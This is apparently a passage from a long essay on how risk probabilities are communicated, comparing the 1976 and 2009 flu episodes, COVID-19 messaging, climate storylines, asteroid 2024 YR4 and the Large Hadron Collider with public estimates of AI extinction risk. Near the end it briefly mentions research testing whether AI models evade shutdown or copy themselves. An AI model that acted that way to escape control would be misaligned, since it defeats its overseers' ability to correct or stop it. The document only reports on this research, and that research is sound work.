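| Most of the expert advisers | Nobody at the time | 2% to 20% |
| David Sencer, CDC director, in a memo | Health secretary David Mathews | "Strong possibility" |
| A senior health official, when Mathews asked for the probability | Mathews | "Unknown" |
| Mathews, in a note | The budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
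| President Gerald Ford | The public | "A very real possibility" |

Mathews's note stated a possibility as a certainty. It also failed to separate the chance of a pandemic from the chance that it would be as deadly as 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that these were different, and that few of the experts expected a pandemic that deadly. If both chances were 2%, the chance of a repeat of 1918 was 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.04%, or 4 in 10,000. If both were 20%, it was 4%. If a repeat would have killed a million people, the expected deaths were 400 in the first case and 40,000 in the second.

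A numerical estimate might not have changed the decision to act, because Mathews took "unknown" to mean more than zero and thought that was enough. He later said that no politician could face voters after a pandemic and explain that the chance had been only "two or five percent". But an estimate could have affected which action the government chose. At the March meeting one adviser, Russell Alexander, asked what evidence would make them stockpile the vaccine instead of giving it to everyone, and nobody answered. CDC staff had already rejected a stockpile because flu can cross the country by plane in days, while a vaccine takes two weeks to work. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government should still have made the vaccine at once and waited for a clear trigger, such as a second outbreak, before using it.

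The officials who refused to give Mathews and Ford a number were proud of it, because they thought precise figures would mislead laymen. Neustadt and Fineberg argue that numbers help laymen, because experts who give different ones have to explain why, which reveals their assumptions. Past pandemics also offered a rough check on the experts' private estimates. One count found ten definite flu pandemics in 250 years and ten more possible ones, with average gaps of 24 years between the definite ones and 12 years between all of them. That implies a 4% to 8% chance in any one year, which is within the range of those estimates.

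Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 died shortly after getting their shots at the same Pittsburgh clinic, and nine states suspended the programme. A CDC official then explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 people aged 70 to 74 die on any given day, so some were bound to die soon after a vaccination. The explanation was correct, but CDC staff had foreseen such deaths and could have given it earlier. They had kept quiet, partly for fear that a warning would discourage people from getting vaccinated.

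By mid-December more than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and doctors had begun to report that some of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare and occasionally fatal paralysis. *Vaccine Hesitancy*, a review, puts the increase at about one extra case per 100,000 people vaccinated, which comes to 400 or more in all. That risk would have been minor in a pandemic, but no pandemic had come, so the vaccine had no benefit to outweigh it. The government stopped the programme on 16 December.

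Critics called the programme a fiasco because the pandemic never came. That is weak evidence against it, since an event with a 2% to 20% chance fails to happen at least four times in five. Sencer, who lost his job, defended the decision thirty years later in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). He and Millar argue that officials should prefer doing too much to doing too little when people could die. They also say that CDC deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, although Sencer's memo gave its death toll in the second line of facts. Neustadt and Fineberg make a stronger criticism, that the government committed itself to vaccinating everyone before it had to and never said what would change its mind.

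### Britain's 65,000 deaths, 2009

A different swine flu reached Britain in April 2009. On 16 July the government published planning assumptions for hospitals and other services. In the worst case, 30% of a population of about 62 million would fall ill and 0.35% of those would die:

0.30 × 62,000,000 × 0.0035 ≈ 65,000 deaths

About 30 people had died by then, according to PharmaTimes' *Swine flu*. The government cut its worst case to 19,000 deaths in September and 1,000 in October. The official review, *The 2009 Influenza Pandemic* (Hine, 2010), reports 457 known deaths.

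Hine reports that the chief medical officer for England was very careful to tell journalists that 65,000 deaths was a figure to plan against, not a prediction. Some journalists reported it that way, but many people still came to believe that the government was predicting that toll. A year later The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn* called the worst case "far too pessimistic", as if it had been a forecast, although a well-chosen worst case will nearly always exceed the actual outcome.

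The term "reasonable worst case" was part of the problem. Hine explains that each assumption was a reasonable worst case by itself, but that combining them produced an increasingly unlikely scenario. If three independent assumptions each have a 1 in 10 chance of turning out that badly, the chance that all three do is 1 in 1,000. An AI scenario built from several pessimistic steps can mislead in the same way, because a reader who finds each step plausible may think the whole scenario is plausible too.

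The early models were unreliable because nobody knew how many people had caught the virus without noticing, but later in the year, after the first wave, the modellers forecast the second very accurately. Hine found that the government never used those forecasts in public because attention was still on the planning assumptions. People who wanted to know what was likely to happen instead got a number meant for worst-case planning.

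Andrew Miller, who chaired the House of Commons science committee, wanted the government to talk about "most probable scenarios" instead, according to UK Parliament's *Scientific evidence report published* (2011). This would work for flu but badly for AI, because even if Turner's one in three is right, the most probable outcome is that humanity survives, and a briefing limited to that outcome would leave out the danger. Miller also asked for the range of possibilities and the likelihood of each, which suits AI much better. In a Commons debate recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Scientific Advice (Emergencies)*, the reply to such criticism was that it is better to be honest about the worst and see events turn out milder than the reverse. That is a good reason to publish a worst case, but it doesn't justify leaving out the probability.

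The missing probability also made it hard to say whether the response was worth its cost of more than £1.2 billion. Hine called the response "proportionate and effective" and treated the vaccine as insurance against a severe virus, so the question was how much to pay for it. If ministers had given the worst case a 5% chance and expected their measures to prevent half the deaths, they would have been paying about £740,000 for each of 1,625 expected deaths prevented. At a 0.5% chance, the cost would have been £7.4 million per expected death prevented. Both figures use only what people could have believed in July 2009, not the 457 deaths.

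### "Low risk" in early 2020

On 22 January 2020 English health officials raised their rating of the risk that the new coronavirus posed to the British public from "very low" to "low". Eight days later the UK's four chief medical officers raised the rating to "moderate". They said they didn't think the risk to individuals had changed, but that the government should plan for all eventualities. The same scale was therefore used for both a person's current chance of catching the virus and the country's chance of a later disaster.

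American officials sent a similarly mixed message. On 25 February Nancy Messonnier of the CDC told reporters that the question was no longer whether the virus would spread in the United States but when. The next day President Donald Trump said the risk to Americans "remains very low". The two statements could both be defended, since Messonnier was describing the future and Trump the present, when few Americans had the virus. But a listener who took Trump's statement as an answer to Messonnier's would have concluded that there was little to prepare for.

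When something grows exponentially, the future risk can be far higher than the present risk. Suppose 1,000 people in a country of 67 million have a virus, and the number doubles every three days. Today about 1 person in 67,000 has it. After 30 days, or ten doublings, about a million people have it, which is 1 person in 65. Calling the risk "low" on the first day is accurate for that day but is not a forecast for the following month.

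Telling people that their own risk is low may also have discouraged them from protecting others. Toby Wise and colleagues surveyed about 1,600 Americans in mid-March 2020. Respondents thought they were less likely than the average person to catch the virus. Their estimates of their own chance of infection predicted hand washing and social distancing better than their beliefs about passing the virus on did.

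Britain went into lockdown on 23 March 2020. According to *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (UK Covid-19 Inquiry), the chair of the public inquiry concluded that all four UK governments had failed to appreciate the scale of the threat early that year. Dunton's *Covid Inquiry* (2025) reports the inquiry's finding that the delay could have led to more than 20,000 additional deaths. That estimate comes from hindsight and modelling, but the criticism also rests on evidence available at the time. By late February, Wuhan and northern Italy had shown how quickly a few cases could fill hospitals.

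AI estimates can cause the same confusion. In 2022 the superforecasters gave AI a one in a million chance of causing extinction by 2030 and a 0.38% chance by 2100. An official who says "the risk from today's systems is very low" is agreeing with the first estimate, but the audience may think the official is denying the second. Giving the risk for both dates in one sentence would be safer. The parallel is limited because epidemiologists could measure a doubling time within weeks, while nobody has measured how fast the danger from AI grows or shown that it grows exponentially.

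### Blood clots and the AstraZeneca vaccine, 2021

Hine suggested in 2010 that officials compare the risk of a vaccine directly with the risk of the disease, and British officials did this in April 2021. By the end of March they had received 79 reports of unusual blood clots after about 20 million doses of AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine, or roughly 4 per million doses, and 19 of the patients had died. On 7 April they presented charts from the Winton Centre in Cambridge, where Freeman and Spiegelhalter worked. For each age group, one bar showed the intensive-care admissions the vaccine would prevent over 16 weeks, and an opposing bar showed the serious clots it would cause. These are the figures for people with a low chance of exposure to the virus, similar to the level in Britain that March.

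| Age | Intensive-care admissions prevented per 100,000 people | Serious clots caused per 100,000 people |
|---|---|---|
| 20–29 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| 30–39 | 2.7 | 0.8 |
| 40–49 | 5.7 | 0.5 |
| 50–59 | 10.5 | 0.4 |
| 60–69 | 14.1 | 0.2 |

The charts avoided several of the problems in the earlier episodes. They gave both risks the same denominator, so readers did not have to compare 1 in 90,000 with 1 in 125,000. They also showed why advice could differ by age without the vaccine being simply "safe" or "unsafe". Other versions used higher levels of infection. At the level of the winter peak, the vaccine would have prevented 6.9 admissions per 100,000 people in their twenties, which would have reversed the comparison for that group. The government's advisers recommended that healthy adults under 30 get a different vaccine where possible. The charts left out some considerations, such as the protection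 vaccinated people give to others, and readers had to decide for themselves whether a clot was worse than a stay in intensive care.

British confidence in the vaccine held up, with 77% of Britons considering it safe in YouGov's March poll and 75% after the April announcement. Germany, France and Spain had suspended the vaccine altogether for a few days in March, and afterwards more than half of the people polled in each country considered it unsafe. The countries differed in too many other ways to credit the charts for this contrast. Britain had helped to develop the vaccine and had given it to millions of people, while the French were already unusually wary of vaccines.

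An experiment by Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues (2021) gives firmer evidence on openness. More than 13,000 Danes and Americans read descriptions of a new COVID-19 vaccine. Openness about its drawbacks made people less willing to take it but increased their trust in the health authorities. Vague reassurance didn't make them more willing, and it reduced trust. A government that expects to need public trust again therefore has reason to disclose drawbacks, even though doing so may reduce vaccinations in the short term.

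A similar chart for an AI safety rule would compare the deaths the rule might prevent with the benefits it might delay, such as new medicines. There are no agreed figures for either. The Winton Centre's idea of drawing the chart several times could help. One version could use the superforecasters' estimate and another the AI experts', so that readers can see whether the choice depends on whom they believe.

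### Whether false alarms destroy trust

Officials often worry that a warning that doesn't come true will make people ignore the next one, and the 1976 swine flu programme is a standard example. Discover's *The Public Health Legacy of the 1976 Swine Flu Outbreak* repeats the claim that it set off "an enduring public backlash against flu vaccination". But Neustadt and Fineberg, writing less than two years after the programme ended, thought the effect on the general public was small and might even be positive, since millions of people had heard of flu shots for the first time. They admitted that "nobody has good information" on this.

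They did find damage among people who followed health policy closely. Journalists had seen the CDC as almost the last federal agency above suspicion, and one television science reporter said it had now lost its innocence. When the government proposed a modest flu programme in 1978, members of a Senate subcommittee scoffed that it came from "the same folks who brought us swine flu". This may be the more important audience for AI, because legislators and journalists decide whether a later warning gets attention.

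The British record doesn't show a collapse in trust either. In England, about 72% of people aged 65 and over had the seasonal flu vaccine in the winter of the 2009 pandemic, and about 73% had it the following winter. These people had long been getting the vaccine, so the figures can't show whether others became more sceptical.

Weather warnings provide better evidence, because forecasters issue thousands of them. Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter (2009) compared American tornadoes and found that deaths were 12% to 29% higher where the recent rate of false alarms was one standard deviation higher. That is serious harm, though far from a complete loss of trust. Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter (1998) surveyed South Carolina residents after two hurricanes threatened the state but struck North Carolina. Few said the false alarms would affect whether they evacuated next time.

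The wording of a warning may matter more than a small change in how often it is wrong. In an experiment by Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn (2015), people decided each night whether to pay to salt a town's roads, with a large penalty if untreated roads froze. They followed a computer's advice less when it gave more false alarms, but lowering the false-alarm rate slightly made no clear difference. Adding the probability of freezing improved both their trust in the advice and their decisions. A mild night gives people reason to feel deceived if the forecast was "frost expected", but not if it was "30% chance of frost".

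### What AI lacks

The weather result may not carry over fully to AI, because the people salting roads could check the probabilities against what happened each night. Pandemics fall between weather and AI in this respect. They are rare, but they have a base rate, meaning a known frequency of past cases, and they recur, so governments can correct their mistakes. Britain's modellers improved within months because they could test their work against new data on deaths and infections. AI catastrophe has no base rate, and if it caused extinction, nobody would be left to correct the mistakes.

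Warnings about a small risk are likely to look like false alarms afterwards. If the AI experts' 3% estimate is right, there is a 97% chance that humanity survives the century and people could look back on the warnings as mistaken, whereas after extinction nobody would be left to review them. Survival would still be slight evidence for the sceptics, since they gave it a higher probability. Anyone who warns of a 3% risk should therefore say at the time that extinction is unlikely.

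The most useful part of the 1976 record is Alexander's unanswered question about what evidence would change the plan. Some people have begun to answer it for AI. The sceptics in the 22-person project, for example, named a finding about models' ability to evade shutdown that would raise their estimate tenfold. A government could decide in advance what measure such a finding would trigger and have that measure ready, as the US government could have stockpiled the swine flu vaccine.

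But the trigger for AI would have to be something that happens earlier and looks less alarming than the one Neustadt and Fineberg accepted for influenza. They concluded that nobody could confirm another 1918 until people somewhere had died of it, and that mass vaccination should wait until then. A flu virus that kills people in one country can leave other countries time to respond. With an AI system capable of causing extinction, the first confirmed deaths might come too late.

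## The record from climate change, asteroids and particle colliders

Climate scientists, astronomers and physicists have had to describe dangers that have fewer precedents than pandemics, and sometimes none. The methods they developed have been in use long enough for some weaknesses to become clear.

### How the climate panel came to report unlikely outcomes separately

In 2007 the UN's climate panel projected that seas would rise by 18 to 59 centimetres by the 2090s. That range left out any future acceleration in ice-sheet flow, because the models couldn't represent it. The panel noted the omission in its report, but many readers still took 59 centimetres as the upper limit.

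Much of the West Antarctic ice sheet rests on rock below sea level that slopes down towards the interior. If warm water melts the edge of the ice back to where the ice is thicker, the ice flows out faster and the edge retreats further. Scientists call this marine ice sheet instability. A more speculative process, marine ice cliff instability, would begin if the floating ice in front of a glacier broke up and left cliffs so tall that they collapsed under their own weight.

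In its 2013 assessment, the panel allowed for such gaps by calling the models' "very likely" range only "likely", as RealClimate's *Sea level in the IPCC 6th assessment report (AR6)*, a post on a blog by climate scientists, explains. The panel was then using one range to express both the spread of the models' results and its doubts about the models.

The panel separated the two in its 2021 Sixth Assessment. These are its sea level projections for very high emissions, relative to the 1995 to 2014 average.

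| What the projection covers | Rise by 2100 | Panel's confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Likely range, using processes that scientists understand fairly well | 0.63–1.01 m | Medium |
| Central two-thirds of projections that add the unstable ice processes | 0.63–1.60 m | Low |
| 95th percentile of the same projections | 2.3 m | Low |

In its summary for governments, the panel described the extreme case in words, writing that a sea level rise approaching 2 metres by 2100 and 5 metres by 2150 "cannot be ruled out due to deep uncertainty in ice sheet processes". Deep uncertainty means experts don't know the probabilities or can't agree on them.

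The panel also tried to keep its caveats from being dropped when others reused its figures. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* reviews how regional assessments and policy guidance had simplified earlier projections, and says that this evidence influenced the new presentation. The distinction between confidence levels survived at least in New Zealand, where NZ SeaRise publishes a medium-confidence set of local projections up to 2150 and a low-confidence set up to 2300.

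The wording still leaves planners with a problem, because "cannot be ruled out" could describe a 5% chance or a one in a million chance. The 95th percentile of 2.3 metres seems to imply a 5% chance of a larger rise, but the panel had low confidence in it. Other scientists chose different limits. Working with people who plan coastal defences, van de Wal (2022) put the high end for similar emissions at 1.6 metres by 2100.

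"Low likelihood" can also describe probabilities that are fairly high by the standards of the AI debate. The IPCC (the climate panel) judged it very likely, meaning at least a 90% chance, that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would eventually warm the planet by 2 to 5 °C, and it called values outside that range low-likelihood outcomes. If the remaining probability is split evenly, warming of more than 5 °C has up to a 5% chance. The AI experts' 3% estimate for extinction would fit in the same category.

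An AI briefing could copy this separation by giving the main medians first and then listing, under a separate heading, the outcomes for which nobody has a defensible number. This would suit specific routes to disaster better than the overall risk of extinction, for which people have already published numbers.

### Storylines

The panel called its extreme sea-level case a storyline. Theodore Shepherd and colleagues set out this approach in 2018, defining a storyline as a physically consistent account of how events could unfold, with no probability attached. The sea-level storyline combines high emissions, the early break-up of Antarctica's ice shelves, the two instabilities and faster melting in Greenland. Global Tipping Points' *Ice sheets* (2023) describes it as a qualitative approach that shows why planners can't discount a very high rise.

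An engineer can assess whether a flood barrier would survive the events in a storyline, which is easier than designing for a probability distribution nobody trusts. Storylines also help people decide what to monitor. Van de Wal's team concluded that the timing of ice-shelf collapse matters most for the high end of sea-level rise, so satellites that monitor the shelves could give early warning.

The main argument against storylines is that nobody can calculate an expected loss without a probability. A government with two frightening storylines and money to prepare for only one has no way to choose between them. Readers may also infer a probability from how convincing the story sounds. In 1983 Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people, and another group for the chance of an earthquake in California that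 would cause such a flood. The second group gave a higher probability, although every flood that fits its description would also count as a flood in North America.

AI storylines carry the same risk. Someone who uses one to inform people should say that it is one of many possible routes to an outcome, and that its details make it less likely than the outcome itself.

### The dispute over neglected extremes

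In August 2022, Luke Kemp and colleagues argued in *Climate Endgame* that scientists had dangerously neglected the possibility that climate change could cause worldwide societal collapse or even human extinction. Some of the same researchers had earlier counted the temperatures mentioned in reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) and found that warming of 3 °C or more received less attention than its probability warranted. Kemp and colleagues blamed this neglect on a scientific culture that prefers cautious claims, and asked the IPCC for a special report on catastrophic climate change.

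Matthew Burgess, Roger Pielke Jr. and Justin Ritchie replied that the literature already overstated the extremes. They argued that thousands of studies relied on emissions scenarios that had become implausible as the world's energy use changed. Kemp's group answered that moderate emissions could still cause extreme warming if the climate proved more sensitive than expected.

Both complaints can be right, because Burgess and his co-authors were discussing how much carbon people will emit, and Kemp's group was discussing how much damage might follow. The two questions interact in the sea-level storyline, where the figure of 2 metres by 2100 assumes very high emissions. The critics call such emissions implausible, and the panel considered them unlikely. A newspaper that reports "2 metres by 2100" without mentioning the emissions assumption overstates the danger. But a planner who discards the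 storyline because of that assumption may miss the risk that an ice sheet is less stable than expected.

AI forecasts that assume rapid progress or no regulation can provoke the same argument. Some people object to the assumption and others to the predicted consequences, and they can argue for a long time without noticing that they are disputing different claims.

### Whether alarming climate messages lead to action

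Communicators have long worried that frightening people about the climate makes them give up. Saffron O'Neill and Sophie Nicholson-Cole reported in 2009 that dramatic images made climate change seem important but also left people feeling unable to do anything about it. In two small experiments published in 2011, Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer found that dire messages increased scepticism among people who believed strongly that the world is just. Messages that ended with possible solutions didn't have this effect.

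Optimistic messages can also backfire. Matthew Hornsey and Kelly Fielding reported in 2016 that a message about progress on emissions made people feel less at risk, which weakened their motivation to reduce emissions.

The largest test of climate messages suggests that the best message depends on what communicators want people to do. Madalina Vlasceanu and colleagues tried 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries, in a study published in 2024. Information designed to provoke negative emotions increased willingness to share climate information the most, by about 12%. Writing a letter to someone in a future generation increased policy support the most, but by less than 3%. Participants could also do a tedious online task that paid for real trees. None of the interventions increased the number of trees, and several reduced it.

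These results suggest that a frightening message can spread widely without producing much effort, but they don't support the claim that alarm generally paralyses people. The gap between spread and effort could be larger for AI, because people frightened about extinction by AI can do little except press politicians to act, whereas those frightened about the climate can also fly less or insulate their homes. The Oxford experiment with fearful and hopeful articles about AI is more directly relevant, and there too the best tone depended on the goal.

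### The Torino scale

Astronomers attach probabilities to most of their asteroid warnings, and since 1999 they have also scored each warning on the Torino scale, which runs from 0 to 10 and combines the chance that the asteroid hits Earth with the damage it would do. At level 0, the chance is effectively zero or the object is too small to matter. Levels 5 to 7 are for serious but uncertain threats of regional or global devastation, and levels 8 to 10 are for certain collisions, in order of increasing damage.

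The first version of the Torino scale for asteroid hazards frightened people. Rayl (2005), in *Astronomers Revise Torino Scale Asteroid Advisory System*, interviewed the scale's creator, Richard Binzel of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Level 1 had meant "events meriting careful monitoring", which was routine to astronomers, but Binzel found that the public took it to mean that scientists were worried. The revision kept the same calculations but renamed level 1 "a routine discovery" and changed levels 2 to 4 from "meriting concern" to "meriting attention by astronomers".

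The astronomer Brian Marsden thought the scale was still flawed because it ignored how little astronomers know about a new asteroid's orbit. According to *Impact risk scale revised* (Adler, 2005), he proposed dividing the time astronomers had tracked an object by the time left until the possible impact, and ignoring objects with a ratio below 0.01. But this rule would only have postponed the scare over asteroid 2024 YR4, which could have hit Earth in 2032. The asteroid would have passed Marsden's threshold around 23 January 2025, a few days before it reached level 3.

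Level 3 means a 1% or greater chance of a collision that would cause localised destruction, so an asteroid of this size would be rated level 3 whether its chance of impact was 1% or 90%. Binzel told Live Science, in *'Just the tip of the iceberg'*, that the only higher level 2024 YR4 could have reached was 8, for a certain local collision. An AI score built the same way would not show some changes that matter a great deal to a government, such as a rise from 3% to 30%.

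### Asteroid 2024 YR4

A telescope in Chile detected the asteroid 2024 YR4 on 27 December 2024. It was about 60 metres wide, large enough to devastate a city. *Lessons Learned from Near-Earth Asteroid 2024 YR4* (Borzych, 2025) reconstructs the events of the following months for NASA from 36 interviews and about 900 emails. The table gives the chance of an impact on 22 December 2032.

| Date | Chance of hitting Earth |
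|---|---|
| 27 December 2024 | about 0.05% |
| 21 January 2025 | 0.55% |
| 28 January | 1.2% |
| 18 February | 3.1% |
| 19 February | 1.5% |
| 20 February | 0.28% |
| 24 February | 0.004% |

The peak of 3.1% was the highest impact probability NASA has ever recorded for an asteroid of this size or larger. *2024 YR4* (2026), a paper on possible earlier images of the asteroid, reports that only two other asteroids had been above level 1 before 2024. One of them, the much larger Apophis, briefly reached level 4 in 2004.

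The probability rose because astronomers were narrowing down where the asteroid would be. For example, an asteroid that is equally likely to cross Earth's path anywhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long has a 1% chance of hitting Earth, which is about 13,000 kilometres wide. If better observations shorten the line to 430,000 kilometres and Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3%, although the asteroid's path hasn't changed. If further observations shorten the line so that Earth is no longer on it, the chance drops to zero.

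However, a sound forecast can't be expected to rise on average. If an asteroid has a 1% chance of impact and astronomers halve the line of its possible positions, Earth is equally likely to be on the half they keep or the half they rule out, so the chance becomes either 2% or zero. Of the asteroids that start at 0.05%, at most about 1 in 20 should ever reach 1%. The public mostly hears about those few, which makes a rise look more typical than it is. Of the asteroids that reach 1%, about 99 in 100 should later drop to zero, and the chance for the other one should keep rising until it hits Earth.

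The European Space Agency (ESA) had already explained this pattern in *How asteroids go from threat to no sweat* (2022), which notes that the risk often grows and then vanishes, but would grow to 100% for an asteroid on a collision course. In its first statement about 2024 YR4, on 29 January, ESA (2025) gave the chance of a safe pass as "almost 99%" and the chance of impact as 1.2%, and warned that the chance of impact might rise before it fell. Slides for specialists at a meeting of the International Asteroid Warning Network (2025) on 4 February included numerical forecasts, with a worst case above 20% but a probability that would most likely drop below 0.1%.

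The agencies also agreed on what to leave out. NASA decided not to publish a map of where the asteroid might land, because a map would omit the much larger region of space through which the asteroid could pass safely. An amateur put a fairly accurate map online anyway. A newspaper redrew the map to include several countries that weren't on the original, and smaller papers copied the mistake.

Borzych calls the episode "generally a public relations success" and found most coverage accurate. This is NASA's own assessment, and it examined news articles but not what readers understood. Journalists kept asking why the impact probability changed. Scientific American added an editor's note to *‘City Killer’ Asteroid’s Earth Impact Risk Rises and Falls Again* (2025) within hours because the 3.1% in the story had halved. The all-clear may also have reached fewer people than the warning. ESA's page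 with the first warning shows about 192,000 views, compared with 29,000 for ESA's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 no longer poses significant impact risk* (2025). The comparison is rough because the warning page now also carries the all-clear.

Toshi Hirabayashi, who studies planetary defence, argued in an article for The Conversation that an impact probability without context is a poor guide for the public, and suggested waiting for more data or creating new measures. Waiting would have spared people three weeks of worry. But the numbers were already on public websites, and in 2002 a reporter had found such a number and spread the story before astronomers could explain it. Astronomers had chosen openness after experiences like that.

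The ordinary risk from asteroids the size of 2024 YR4 would have been helpful context. ESA says that one hits Earth every few thousand years. If the average gap is 3,000 years, the chance of such an impact in any eight-year period is about 0.27%. At its peak, the estimated chance that 2024 YR4 would hit Earth was about 11 times that.

Governments had also decided in advance that if the chance of impact rose above 1%, the warning network had to notify the United Nations and a second group had to consider planning a space mission. The network sent its notification on 29 January, the first outside an exercise. The mission planners decided to wait until the asteroid faded from view in the spring, when they would have the best data. Deciding in advance what would trigger a response is close to what Russell Alexander had asked for in 1976, when he wanted to know what evidence would change the swine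 flu plan.

By the time the risk to Earth had gone, the asteroid's chance of hitting the Moon was rising, and eventually reached about 4%. In *JWST Observations of Asteroid 2024 YR4 Rule Out a 2032 Lunar Impact*, de Wit, Rivkin and colleagues (2026) report finding the asteroid again with a space telescope in February 2026. They calculated that it will pass about 22,900 kilometres from the Moon's centre, and ruled out any impact on Earth for the next 100 years.

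### The Large Hadron Collider and the flawed-argument formula

Before physicists switched on the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva in 2008, critics feared that its collisions could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a form of "strange matter" that would convert the planet into more of itself. Physicists argued that the danger was negligible. In *Probing the Improbable*, Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008) asked how far to trust such a conclusion when the argument for it could be wrong.

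Let X be the catastrophe and A the claim that the safety argument is sound. A safety report gives only P(X|A), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is sound. The probability that matters for a decision is:

P(X) = P(X|A)P(A) + P(X|not A)P(not A)

Suppose a report puts the risk of disaster at 1 in a billion. A reader thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report's argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster. The possibility that the argument is sound contributes 0.999 × 0.000000001, or just under 1 in a billion, to the reader's overall estimate. The possibility that it is flawed contributes 0.001 × 0.001, or 1 in a million. The total is about 1 in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of error.

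A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if all papers were scrutinized as closely as those in leading journals. They also point to a flaw in the safety case for an earlier collider in New York. That case relied partly on the fact that natural cosmic rays had been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth or the Moon. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, so Earth's survival is weaker evidence than it seems.

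That example also shows that correcting a flawed argument can lower the estimated risk. After making the correction, Tegmark and Bostrom put the risk below 1 in a trillion a year, compared with the earlier analysis's limit of 2 in a billion.

The formula's weak point is P(X|not A), the probability of disaster if the argument fails, which nobody knows. If the reader in the example had set it at 1 in a million instead of 1 in 1,000, the total would have been only about 2 in a billion. Ord and colleagues accept that their figures are illustrations. Critics also say the reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no known mechanism makes dropping the pencil more dangerous than holding it, so the two tiny risks cancel out.

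Independent arguments are the best protection against an error in any one of them. The collider's safety case for black holes had three layers, all of which would have to fail for the danger to be real. Physicists expected any black holes to evaporate at once. If they didn't, they should keep an electric charge, in which case the Earth would already have trapped similar ones made by cosmic rays, and it has survived. If they neither evaporated nor stayed charged, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

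### What the formula means for AI estimates

The chance that an argument is flawed matters most for very low estimates of AI risk. Suppose an argument implies Thorstad's 1 in 5 million, and a listener thinks it is 99% likely to be sound but would otherwise accept the AI experts' 3%. The 1% chance that the argument is flawed then contributes 0.01 × 3% = 0.03% to the listener's estimate, about 1,500 times the original figure. A sceptic can answer that a subjective probability should already include the chance of being wrong, in which case applying the formula would count the same doubt twice. A listener should therefore ask whether the number is the result of an argument or the person's final belief.

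Very high estimates move down for the same reason. If an argument that implies a 99% chance of extinction has an 80% chance of being sound, and the risk is 5% if it is unsound, the total risk is 0.8 × 99% + 0.2 × 5%, or about 80%. This raises the chance of survival from 1% to about 20%.

Estimates between these extremes change much less. If the argument has a 5% chance of being flawed, and the risk is 10% if it is, an estimate of 3% becomes 3.35%. Doubts about the argument therefore give little reason to dismiss the experts' median, but they are a good reason to distrust estimates close to zero or certainty.

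### How AI differs

| Danger | Past cases | Agreed model | Later correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ice-sheet collapse | Traces of higher seas in the distant past | For the middle of the range, but not for the extremes | Over decades, as the ice responds |
| Asteroid impact | Craters and recorded impacts | Yes | Within weeks, years before any impact |
| Collider disaster | None, despite countless natural collisions | Mostly established physics | Only by finding flaws in the safety argument |
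| Extinction by AI | None | None | Only for forecasts of earlier events |

The asteroid case shows the value of an agreed model most clearly. On 18 February 2025, three centres working separately from the same observations estimated the chance of impact at 3.1%, 2.8% and 2.3%. The AI experts and superforecasters, by contrast, differed by a factor of eight after four months of discussion. Anyone with the data could check why the asteroid estimate fell, whereas a change in a published AI estimate could come from new evidence, a different group of respondents or a differently worded question.

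AI is closer to the ice sheets in that experts on both disagree about mechanisms that nobody has observed from start to finish. But glaciologists can measure a glacier's retreat each year and compare it with their models. The nearest equivalent for AI is testing whether AI models evade shutdown or copy themselves, and researchers disagree about how much a given result should change the probability of extinction.

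Astronomers could also tell people when to expect an answer, which nobody can do for AI. If the observations in early 2025 had not settled whether 2024 YR4 would hit Earth, telescopes could have observed it again in 2028, four years before the possible impact.

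## Numbers about AI extinction in public debate, 2023 to 2026

Some warnings about extinction by AI included a number, some didn't, and in others the number changed before it reached the public. The warnings competed with other news, so this record can show what followed each one but not what it caused.

### A statement without a number

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a "global priority" and placed that risk beside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

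The sentence gave no probability, so people with different estimates could all sign it. Dario Amodei of Anthropic has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10% to 25%, while Sam Altman of OpenAI appears in one list of estimates only as "above 0%". But readers had to guess what the comparison meant. It ranked AI as a priority, but someone could easily have taken it to mean that extinction by AI is about as likely as a pandemic, and the world has had several in the past century.

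Numerical estimates spread through interviews and podcasts. In December 2023 the New York Times called p(doom) the "morbid new statistic" sweeping Silicon Valley (Shendruk 2026, *Stop trusting the extinction math*). By 2026 news sites were publishing lists of them. The list in Scribner (2026), *Here's how AI could kill us all*, ranges from AI safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's 99.99% to LeCun's "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". It also includes Elon Musk at about 20% and Hinton at 10% to 20%.

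Scribner warns that some of these people mean extinction and others mean the collapse of civilisation or a loss of human control, so the list doesn't rank them on one scale. The same article has a chart of experts' estimates of "catastrophic harm" from AI between 2025 and 2030, with a top figure of 21.5%. A reader who has just learned what p(doom) means could easily mistake that figure for a forecast of extinction.

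### The warnings of September 2026

Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the first stage of training a model. *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026) quotes his posts on X. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and said, without giving a probability, that people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade".

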